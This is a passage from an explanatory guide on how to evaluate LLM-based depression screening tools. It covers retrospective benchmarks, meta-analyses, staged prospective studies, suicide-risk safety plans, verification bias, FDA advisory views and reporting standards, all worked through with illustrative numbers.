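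| | Models alone, given the full scenario | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using an LLM chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show that information was lost both when participants described the scenario and when they used the models' replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left important details out of their first message. Many participants also left a relevant condition out of their final answer after a model had mentioned it. The models suggested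 an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The models' scores on matching questions from medical licensing exams were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Users simulated by an LLM did better than real people, varied less, and predicted the real results only weakly. This matters for developers who test a screening chatbot on simulated patients, because a simulated patient answers every question fully and does not tire of the conversation.

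The figures may not apply directly to screening, because participants were acting and some might have tried harder if the headache had been their own. The three models are now old, and current ones may ask better follow-up questions. A screening tool can also ask everyone the same questions, so people have less to decide about what to mention. Still, the losses came from the exchange between person and model, so a higher score for the model alone doesn't guarantee that they will shrink.

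In screening, patients can still be lost after the conversation with the tool. If the invented tool flags 85 of 100 patients with depression, the nurse acts on 90% of the flags, and 70% of the patients she contacts come to the diagnostic interview, then about 54 of the 100 (85 × 0.9 × 0.7) reach someone who can diagnose them. A benchmark measures only how many patients the tool flags. To test the whole process, researchers need to have people like the intended patients use the tool and count how many of them get as far as an assessment.

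### What the literature adds up to

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published by March 2026 on general-purpose models. Of the 66 studies, 37 used vignettes or simulations, 22 were retrospective and only 7 were prospective. Two of the 29 studies on screening and diagnosis were prospective. One was the Zhengzhou chatbot study by Jin and colleagues. The other used an LLM to rate the mood of short written responses and predicted changes in people's depression, which is closer to monitoring than to screening.

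Eight studies reported enough data to combine their results. For GPT-4, four estimates gave a pooled sensitivity of 0.83 and a pooled specificity of 0.77. If 10% of patients had the condition, a tool with those averages would flag 83 patients correctly and 207 wrongly per 1,000 screened, so 29% of flagged patients would have the condition (the positive predictive value).

| GPT-4, four estimates | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
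|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.38–0.97 | 0.02–1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.77 | 0.52–0.91 | 0.10–0.99 |

The confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is. The prediction interval gives the range of results the model might get in another setting, which is closer to what a clinic needs to know. For sensitivity, that range is 2% to 100%, too wide to be a useful prediction.

Part of that width comes from having only four estimates, and the rest from differences between the studies. They covered depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk, and their reference standards ranged from questionnaires to a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Leung and colleagues grouped these conditions because there were too few studies of any single disorder, and they warn against reading the averages as the accuracy for depression. The interval shows that the published average can't be used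 to predict what a particular clinic would get, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 screening for depression in one clinic could have a sensitivity of 2%. The models tested (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) are also several generations old. Newer ones might do better, but no comparable set of studies exists for them.

Leung and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on screening as low. They also noted that people with complicated conditions may be missing from many studies, which would make the models look better than they are.

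Bleuze reviewed 201 studies, most of which used older language models such as BERT that researchers train to sort text into categories. She looked at where bias could enter, from the choice of condition to the use of the finished tool, and whether anyone had tried to make the tools clinically useful.

| What Bleuze found | Studies (of 201) |
|---|---|
| Used posts from social media or online forums | 133 (66%) |
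| Did not state the number of participants | 122 (61%) |
| Reported any demographic information | 43 (21%) |
| Worked on English text | 153 (76%) |
| Had at least one author from a medical field | 76 (38%) |
| Described rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting | 0 |

When a paper doesn't report participants' age, sex or ethnic background, neither readers nor a clinic that adopts the tool can check whether it misses more people in one group than in another. Only five studies discussed fairness between groups. Studies without a medical author were more likely to use social media posts, which are easy to collect, but researchers usually can't confirm the posters' diagnoses or ask for their consent.

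Bleuze suggests that few studies tested clinical use because many were retrospective and the researchers had no contact with the patients. A retrospective study can't measure whether a tool helps patients, because the model processes each transcript too late to affect the patient's care.

### What existing data are good for

Retrospective tests are still worth doing. They are cheap because the interviews, and often the diagnoses, already exist. A wrong answer can't affect the care of someone whose treatment is over, although researchers still have to protect the person's privacy. Researchers can also compare many more versions of a tool than they could with patients in a clinic. Lin ran 880 configurations on the same 189 people, which would be impossible if each configuration required a new interview.

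Scores on existing data are most useful for ruling tools out. Most of the problems in this section, such as labels that come from the same conversation, questions that give away the answer, familiar data and obvious cases, push scores up. A tool that does badly despite these advantages is unlikely to do better without them. Suppose a clinic requires a sensitivity of at least 80%, and a tool finds 55 of 100 people with depression on an easy benchmark (invented numbers). The upper end of the confidence interval is only 64%, so there is little point in trying the tool on patients.

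A poor benchmark score is a reason to reject a tool only if the benchmark is at least as easy as the clinic. Zhu and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 28% on interviews that never touch on symptoms, which doesn't rule out a tool that will ask about sleep, mood and appetite. Bad transcripts, wrong labels or a badly chosen cut-off can also make a good tool look poor. Before rejecting a tool, researchers should correct the cut-off using data from a few dozen labelled people and check a sample of the labels by hand.

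A clinic can also make its retrospective data more representative of its future patients. Instead of a public dataset, it could use stored recordings, with consent, of all the patients who came in over several months, including borderline cases and conversations that broke off early. Clinicians who haven't seen the tool's output could interview those patients or, failing that, review their records. This sample would match the clinic's prevalence and its mix of mild and severe cases, and the model can't have been trained on it. Diagnoses taken from old records would still miss patients whose depression the clinic had overlooked, and if the tool correctly flagged one of them, the result would be counted as a false alarm.

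## Testing the tool prospectively in patients

Testing a tool on existing recordings can't show whether it helps patients, so the next step is a prospective study, which enrols people as they arrive. Leung and colleagues found only two such studies among 29 on LLM screening and diagnosis.

It makes sense to order the different kinds of prospective study so that the tool doesn't influence decisions about patients until there is evidence that it works.

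| Stage | Who sees the tool's result | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Researchers | Does the tool run properly on this clinic's patients? |
| Accuracy study | Researchers, until a clinician has made the diagnosis | How many people with depression does it find and miss? |
| Supervised use | Clinicians, who make every decision | What do staff do with the flags? |
| Randomised trial | Clinicians, for half of the patients | Do patients get better? |
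| Monitoring | Clinicians, in ordinary care | Does it still work? |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some software as medical devices, discussed similar steps in August 2026. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, summarises them in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) as benchmarking, then "clinical confirmation" (which can include silent use or a prospective study), then surveillance after launch.

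### Planning for suicidal thoughts before the first patient

The invented practice does not use its tool to assess suicide risk, but some patients will mention suicide to it anyway. The team can't avoid this by excluding people at risk, because before the screening nobody knows who they are. The safety plan has to be ready even for a silent trial, where staff don't see the scores but patients are still talking. At a minimum:

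1. A named clinician is on duty whenever patients use the tool, and the tool is switched off when nobody is.
2. The tool collects a phone number and current location at the start, in case the patient leaves or the connection drops.
3. Any mention of suicide or self-harm reaches the clinician within minutes, whether or not the tool produced a score. A blocked or empty reply also triggers an alert.
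4. The patient immediately sees who will contact them and how to reach a crisis line.
5. The consent form explains that staff may read the conversation and act on it.
6. Staff rehearse the whole sequence by posing as patients, including one who stops answering.

In early studies, a person should read every conversation, because software that detects risk is not reliable enough to choose which ones to read. Limbic, a company whose AI voice agent gives therapy by phone, uses a model to detect messages about suicide or abuse. According to Innolitics, the model's F1 score was 0.69 on 2,626 messages. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the model missed 31% of those about suicide or abuse.

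In the Dartmouth researchers' randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, a classifier looked for signs of crisis, but staff also monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A screening study with 20 short conversations a day can easily have staff monitor them in the same way.

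If even one patient's disclosure reaches nobody, the team should pause enrolment until it has found the cause. The team should set this rule in advance, because after a near miss it will be easy to find a reason to continue.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool assesses current patients, but neither they nor their clinicians see its output. This is simple for a tool that analyses recordings of ordinary appointments. Innolitics points out that a chatbot is harder to test this way because its questions influence what the patient says next. The nearest equivalent is to let patients talk to the chatbot and withhold its score.

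This stage tests whether the tool works with the clinic's microphones, patients' accents, background noise and interruptions. The team should record the valid-output rate, how long each result takes and the share of patients flagged, overall and by age, sex, language and ethnic group. If a tool expected to flag 22% of patients flags 45%, the team can reset the cut-off before anyone receives an unnecessary referral.

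Stopping rules can be simple. Suppose the team will accept at most 5% of patients having no usable result, and 20 of the first 200 have none (invented numbers). The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 7% to 15%, entirely above the limit, so there is no point in continuing until someone has fixed the problem. But a silent trial can't count missed cases unless someone also interviews the patients.

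### Accuracy in patients as they arrive

In an accuracy study, each patient uses the tool and has a diagnostic interview. The team invites every eligible patient in turn, or a random selection, and records how many decline. If staff invite only the people they think will cooperate, the sample will probably lack the patients who are hardest to assess.

The reference standard deserves as much effort as the tool. In *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*, a prospective study of a screening system that was not an LLM, two psychiatrists interviewed each patient independently. If they disagreed, a more senior psychiatrist made the final diagnosis under blinded conditions. All patients completed the assessments in the same order. This is a weakness because an interview with a psychiatrist may change how a person later describes their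 symptoms. Randomising the order avoids this.

The software should lock the tool's result before the interview, and neither the clinician nor the patient should know the result until the interview is over. A patient who has just heard that she may be depressed will probably mention it to the clinician. The interview should take place within a few days of the screening, since symptoms change.

The protocol also needs to fix the configuration, the cut-off, the number of runs, and what happens to patients without a valid output. The main results are the numbers of missed cases and false alarms, with unusable outputs counted by the intention-to-diagnose rule. If the results for a subgroup matter, the team has to plan to recruit enough patients from it. Even a study with 196 depressed patients might include only 30 who are over 65. If the tool found 25 of those, its sensitivity for older patients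 could be anywhere from 66% to 93%.

An early check can save a lot of interviews. Suppose the practice needs a sensitivity of at least 80%, and the tool has found 24 of the first 40 people with depression. The 95% confidence interval is 45% to 74%, which is entirely below 80%, so the study can stop. Stopping early for good results is much less sensible, because a lucky start will make a tool look better than it is.

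### When only flagged people get an interview

Diagnostic interviews are expensive, but interviewing only the people whom the tool flags leads to an error called verification bias. In the invented practice of 1,000 patients, the tool correctly flagged 85 people with depression, wrongly flagged 135 without it and missed 15. A team that interviews only the 220 flagged patients will calculate the positive predictive value correctly (39%), but won't find any of the 15 people whom the tool missed.

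| Who gets an interview | Interviews | Missed cases counted | Sensitivity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 15 | 85% |
| Flagged patients; the team assumes the rest are well | 220 | 0 | 100% |
| Flagged patients; the team adds 3 others whose doctors diagnosed depression | 220 | 3 | 97% |
| Flagged patients and a random fifth of the others | 376 | 3 found, counted as 15 | 85% |

The last row shows the usual remedy. If the team interviews a random share f of the unflagged patients, each person with depression it finds stands for 1/f people:

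sensitivity = flagged people with depression / (flagged people with depression + missed people found / f)

The fifth of unflagged patients is 156 people, three of whom would be expected to have depression. The formula gives 85 / (85 + 3/0.2) = 85%.

That estimate is much less precise than it looks, because it depends on three people. The 95% interval for 3 out of 156 is 0.7% to 5.5%, which means 5 to 43 missed cases among the 780 unflagged patients and a sensitivity of 66% to 94%. Interviewing everyone would have narrowed the sensitivity range to 77% to 91%.

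The team can estimate the number of missed cases more precisely by interviewing more of the patients most likely to have been missed. Suppose 100 of the unflagged patients scored just below the cut-off, and 10 of the 15 missed cases are among them. Interviewing all 100 and a random fifth of the other 680 takes 236 interviews. The team then counts those 10 cases directly and has to estimate only the other 5 from the sample.

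Random selection doesn't help much if many of the selected patients don't attend their assessments. If 90% of flagged patients attend but only half of unflagged patients do, and the unflagged patients with depression are the least likely to attend, the team will again undercount missed cases. It shouldn't replace the missing assessments with a PHQ-9 or old medical records, because that would judge flagged and unflagged patients by different standards.

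### An AI interviewer and nine disorders

*Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) tested Alba, an interviewer that ran on GPT-4 Turbo, with live participants. Alba started with open questions, formed a hypothesis about the person's condition and then went through the diagnostic criteria one by one. Afterwards, the model estimated the likelihood of each of nine disorders, and a likelihood of 50% or more counted as a positive result.

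The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and 248 of them reported a mental health condition. The reference standard was participants' own reports of a clinician's diagnosis. Nobody interviewed them for comparison, though Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would have been a more robust design. They also couldn't rule out that a few participants told Alba their diagnosis.

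A release from Lund University, *AI assisted interviews increase accuracy diagnosing mental illness*, calls the diagnoses "confirmed" and describes Alba as more consistent with them than the rating scales were. The paper is less clear. Its results section reports no significant difference between Alba and the scales after correction for multiple tests, but its table gives p-values of 0.0017 or lower in Alba's favour for obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism and bipolar disorder. The discussion claims an advantage for Alba on those three conditions and on depression.

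The agreement figures have a bigger problem. Sikström and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, but their own sensitivity and specificity imply much lower values:

| Alba, by condition | People reporting it (of 303) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Published kappa | Kappa implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 193 | 74% | 45% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Generalized anxiety | 186 | 63% | 39% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
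| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 32 | 89% | 88% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Autism | 31 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

For depression, a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 45% mean that Alba was right about roughly 192 of 303 people, or 63%. Random guessing that flagged the same share of people would have been right for 55%, so kappa is (0.63 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.19 using unrounded figures. For the two rarer conditions, the published kappa values look like plain agreement, not corrected for chance.

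Whichever numbers are wrong, a clinic can't use the study to estimate how many patients Alba would miss. The PHQ-9 did badly too, with a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 43%, far below its usual 85% for each. This suggests the reference standard was part of the problem, since some people with a diagnosis had probably improved with treatment. However, 57% of participants found the interview very or extremely empathic.

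### Searching old messages as if they were new

*Leveraging Large Language Models and Patient Portal Messages for Early Identification* simulated screening on existing records, although it is labeled a prospective cohort study. The team at Stanford Health Care used messages that patients with heart disease had sent to their clinics. Of 26,578 patients with both heart disease and depression, 2,314 had sent at least one message between the two diagnoses. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, detected depression in 83.6% of these 2,314 patients, on average 660 days before their first recorded depression diagnosis.

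That lead time is less impressive than it sounds because the period covered 1,746 days. A program that flagged every patient on the first day would have been 1,746 days early, with a sensitivity of 100%. An early flag is valuable only if the patient was already depressed when flagged, and we can't tell that from the dates of the diagnoses.

The reported positive predictive value of 51.2% doesn't help a clinic either. Everyone in the cohort eventually had a depression diagnosis, so by the usual definition every flagged patient would be correct. A clinic would run the tool on all its patients with heart disease, and 76.9% of those in these records had no depression diagnosis. Patients who send messages may also differ from those who don't. Nobody acted on the flags, so the study couldn't measure whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

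The same health system has the means to do a real silent trial, in which it would run the model on incoming messages for a few months and have psychiatrists interview the flagged patients and a random sample of the others.

### Letting clinicians see the flags

Once the tool's accuracy is known, clinicians can start to see its results while remaining responsible for every decision. This stage tests the staff and procedures around the tool. The study should record how long flagged patients wait for an assessment, and how often staff dismiss a flag or flag a patient the tool did not.

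An override rate alone doesn't show whether the nurse or the tool was right. In an invented example, the nurse dismisses 40 of the 220 flags, and 12 of those 40 patients have depression. She has prevented 28 unnecessary interviews, but the practice now finds 73 of 100 people with depression instead of 85. The team can learn this only by interviewing the patients whose flags she dismissed as well. It also helps if she writes down her own impression before she sees the flag, because otherwise nobody can tell whether she agreed with the tool or deferred to it.

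According to the FDA's summary of its advisory meeting, a speaker from the American Psychiatric Association noted that staff often ignore frequent alerts, and a committee member doubted that reminders could overcome people's tendency to trust automation. Ignoring the tool and trusting it too much call for opposite remedies, so a study has to measure which one is happening.

Google's feasibility study of AMIE, a conversational system that takes medical histories, shows what close supervision can look like, although it was not about mental health. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent-care appointment while safety supervisors watched each conversation live and could stop it under criteria fixed in advance. They never had to stop one. By the formula for zero events, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%, and it might be higher among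 patients describing severe depression.

Two stopping rules suit this stage. The practice should pause screening if it can't interview flagged patients within the promised two weeks, for example when more than 10% wait longer. It should also pause if a patient comes to harm after the tool cleared them, until someone has worked out whether staff relied on the result.

### Whether patients end up better off

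Finding more people with depression is worthwhile only if it leads to better care. Testing whether it does requires a randomised trial, because depression often improves or worsens by itself. Zuckerman argued for control groups in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* because many patients change for reasons unrelated to any device. People who score high at screening will, on average, score lower later even if nobody intervenes.

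The evidence on depression screening is mixed. The review behind the US Preventive Services Task Force's recommendation pooled eight randomised trials with 10,244 participants. Patients in the screening groups had lower odds of depression after 6 to 12 months (odds ratio 0.60). But many programmes also gave patients or clinicians extra support, so the benefit can't be attributed to the questionnaire alone. In 2013 the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommended against routine screening of adults at average risk, citing the very low quality of the evidence.

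The German DISCOVER trial (Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to what an automated tool would do. It enrolled 1,178 people who had screened positive online and had no current diagnosis, and randomly assigned them to no feedback, standard feedback or tailored feedback. After six months, depression severity did not differ significantly between the groups. An accurate LLM that only displays a result may well not reduce depression severity either.

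A trial of an LLM tool needs to randomise patients before screening, exclude people who already have a diagnosis, and offer the same treatment to both groups. The comparison group should get what the clinic would otherwise use, perhaps a PHQ-9. The main outcome should be symptoms or daily functioning at six months, measured by someone who doesn't know the patient's group. The number of new diagnoses is a poor outcome because false alarms can raise it.

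Such trials have to be large. Suppose screening leads to treatment for 35 more patients per 1,000, and one in five of them recovers who otherwise would not have. If 60 of every 1,000 unscreened patients are still depressed after six months, the figure with screening is 53. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

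With 0.060 and 0.053, this comes to about 17,000 per group. Randomising only flagged patients, as DISCOVER did, requires far fewer people, but researchers must withhold a result they already have from half of them. This design also tests only whether passing on a flag helps, and leaves out the patients the tool missed.

This may explain why such trials are rare even for approved products. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that, of 1,357 AI medical devices the FDA had authorised, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials and three had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission. A clinic can't reasonably wait for a trial of 34,000 patients before trying a tool that is as accurate as its current questionnaire and cheaper to use. But without one, it shouldn't claim that the tool improves patients' health.

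### Watching the tool after launch

After launch, the clinic keeps tracking unusable outputs, flags, overrides and waiting times for each subgroup. Suppose it screens 400 patients a month and normally flags 22%. The standard deviation from chance alone is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 400), or 2.1 percentage points, so a month with fewer than 16% or more than 28% flagged, about three standard deviations from normal, is a reason to investigate. By re-running the same stored transcripts each month, the clinic can tell whether the software or the patients have changed.

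Neither check counts missed cases, so the clinic still needs to interview a random sample of unflagged patients. A small sample won't tell it much quickly. If 1.9% of unflagged patients are depressed, 20 interviews a month would find four or five missed cases a year. The clinic should also search its records for patients the tool didn't flag who later had a crisis or were diagnosed with depression.

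To review conversations at a larger scale, developers may use another LLM. According to Innolitics, Limbic did this with 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users after checking the automated ratings against clinicians' ratings. This works for judging the quality of a therapy session, which is visible in the transcript, but it helps less with screening, because the reviewing model would have to determine whether a patient was depressed, which is what the first model got wrong.

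The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before marketing in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to MedTech Dive. For a screening tool, routine data collected after launch have verification bias, because flagged patients get assessments and the others don't. Monitoring can therefore replace some of the premarket evidence only if the company also pays for interviews of unflagged patients.

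### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices built on generative AI. The main example was a prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depression, so most of the advice concerns treatment, but much of it also applies to screening.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the committee wanted studies done before marketing to enroll participants like real patients and to include false negatives and adverse events in their analyses. The committee also doubted that people on a waiting list were a suitable control group. According to the later minutes, studies should also exclude few people, measure outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, and evaluate the tool in steps that begin with clinician oversight. Members wanted developers to keep collecting the same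 kinds of data after marketing and to watch for declining performance and for uses beyond the original purpose. A speaker from the advocacy group Public Citizen objected that testing for declining performance belongs in the review before marketing.

According to the minutes, the committee thought that a device that diagnosed and treated depression without a clinician would be much riskier than the prescription chatbot, and that one doing the same for several conditions would be the riskiest. Diagnosis requires ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicide risk, and members thought current AI could not do these things reliably. They would want close agreement with clinicians, extensive data from randomised trials and a way for the device to stop when it is uncertain. A tool that flags people for a clinician's interview requires much less trust, provided that the interview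 takes place.

None of this is binding. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance. It poses 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), and drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The agency also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as work in progress.

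By late 2026 the FDA had not authorised any LLM tool for mental health screening. After the discussion paper appeared, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI. In October, Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, written for the maker of a mental health app, found no chatbot authorised to diagnose a mental disorder. The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets a few companies offer devices before authorisation while they collect data (*TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot*). Its four participants, including Limbic, offer treatment or ongoing management, not screening.

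### What happened to Kintsugi

The Californian company Kintsugi came closer than most to getting a screening device authorised. Its software analysed the tone, energy and rhythm of 20 seconds of speech. It ignored what the person said and was not an LLM.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study* describes Kintsugi's pilot, which enrolled 132 adults in California, aiming for an even split between people with and without depression or anxiety. Each had a SCID with a psychiatrist by video and filled in two questionnaires, in random order. The software's recordings came from the SCID, so people were talking about their symptoms. The study excluded people with voice disorders, Parkinson's disease and several other conditions. It was a reasonable pilot, but its conditions were very different from screening patients in a waiting room.

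*Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, Kintsugi's slides for the FDA committee, describes the company's main study as a prospective, double-blind comparison with the SCID. Kintsugi argues on one slide that a tool with sensitivity and specificity of at least 75%, and no clear result for 35% of people, would still be a huge improvement on current screening rates. If depression were as common among the 35% as among everyone else, a tool with 75% sensitivity on the rest would find 0.65 × 0.75, or 49%, of all cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the clinic does for people who get no clear result.

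Kintsugi closed in February 2026 without authorisation, and accounts of its application conflict. The slides refer to the study as part of the company's "De Novo submission" (De Novo is the FDA's route for new kinds of device). In her closing statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, the founder, Chang, writes that the company "navigated the rigorous path" of De Novo clearance, which could suggest that it succeeded. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* reports that the company failed to get clearance in time.

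The best evidence is the FDA's minutes, which describe the submission as "upcoming" in November 2025. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), written as the company closed, states that the company ran out of money before it could file, after four years of meetings with the agency and $16 million spent on regulatory work. None of these accounts mentions a refusal. The FDA most likely never ruled on the device, so the closure is not evidence for or against its accuracy.

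### What a published study has to state

Four reporting standards together cover the stages. Researchers developed each by adapting a general checklist or by expert consensus, and many journals ask for them.

| Standard | Kind of study | Details that matter most for a screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | How patients entered the study, the reference standard and who was blinded, a full table of results against diagnoses, unusable results |
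| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Any study of an LLM in health care | Model version and dates, prompts, settings, how software turned text into results |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with clinicians | Who used the tool and with what training, how often they departed from its advice, errors and harms, changes made during the study |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Tool version, handling of poor or missing input, how the output fed into decisions, analysis of errors |

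An accuracy study of an LLM tool needs the first two together. Readers could have settled the question about Alba's kappa by recalculating it from a table of results against diagnoses, with four numbers per condition.

A reporting checklist makes a study's weaknesses easier to see but doesn't fix them. For example, a team could report every item correctly even though it interviewed only the patients the tool flagged.

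### When the model changes before the trial ends

Providers may replace their models before a trial finishes, and Innolitics points out that they also retire the old versions. This common objection to prospective testing is fair for a randomised trial of 34,000 patients but weaker for an accuracy study. A practice network that screens 100 patients a week would need about 20 weeks to reach the 1,960 patients in the earlier calculation. A developer who runs a downloadable model can also keep the same version for as long as the study takes.

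Many changes to the tool need only a bridging test, a smaller comparison showing that the new version performs like the one that was tested. For a tool that reads transcripts, researchers can run both versions on stored interviews from the accuracy study, whose diagnoses are already known. Suppose the stored interviews include 196 people with depression, and the new version finds 5 whom the old one missed but misses 6 whom the old one found. Sensitivity has fallen by 1/196, or 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.8 points to a rise of 2.8. If the team had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 5 points, the new version passes on sensitivity, and it then needs the same test for specificity.

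As with any test set, the team should not use these interviews to adjust the prompt.

How much to repeat depends on what the change could affect:

| Change | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| New server or software, same model | Repeat test, then compare decisions on stored transcripts |
| New cut-off | Recalculate results from stored scores and check that the clinic can handle the number of flags |
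| New model or prompt that reads the same transcripts | Bridging test on stored interviews, a new cut-off if needed, then a short silent trial |
| Chatbot that asks different questions | New accuracy study with patients |
| New language, age group or kind of clinic | New accuracy study in those patients |
| No clinician reviewing the flags any more | Repeat every stage from supervised use, with a new safety plan |

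Of the tools in the table, the chatbot takes the most work to retest when its model changes. The new model may ask a different second question that the patient's stored answer doesn't fit, so researchers can't replay the old interview. Developers can limit the problem by fixing the questions and using the LLM only to score the answers.

Limbic ran a study of 227 volunteers who each had one therapy session with a human or an AI. It tested four models by themselves and inside its own software, which checks messages before and after the model handles them. According to Innolitics, the models varied in quality by themselves, but their ratings converged inside the software. That is promising, but the ratings measured how well the therapy was delivered, and similar ratings don't guarantee that the models would flag the same patients. Lin's models didn't flag the same patients even though their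 AUCs were nearly equal.

The FDA lets a company describe future updates, and how it will test them, in a predetermined change control plan. With LLMs, however, the provider rather than the device maker often decides when the model changes. A clinic can put similar terms in its contract with the supplier, requiring notice before any change, access to the old version until the bridging test is finished, and the right to go back to paper questionnaires if the new version fails.
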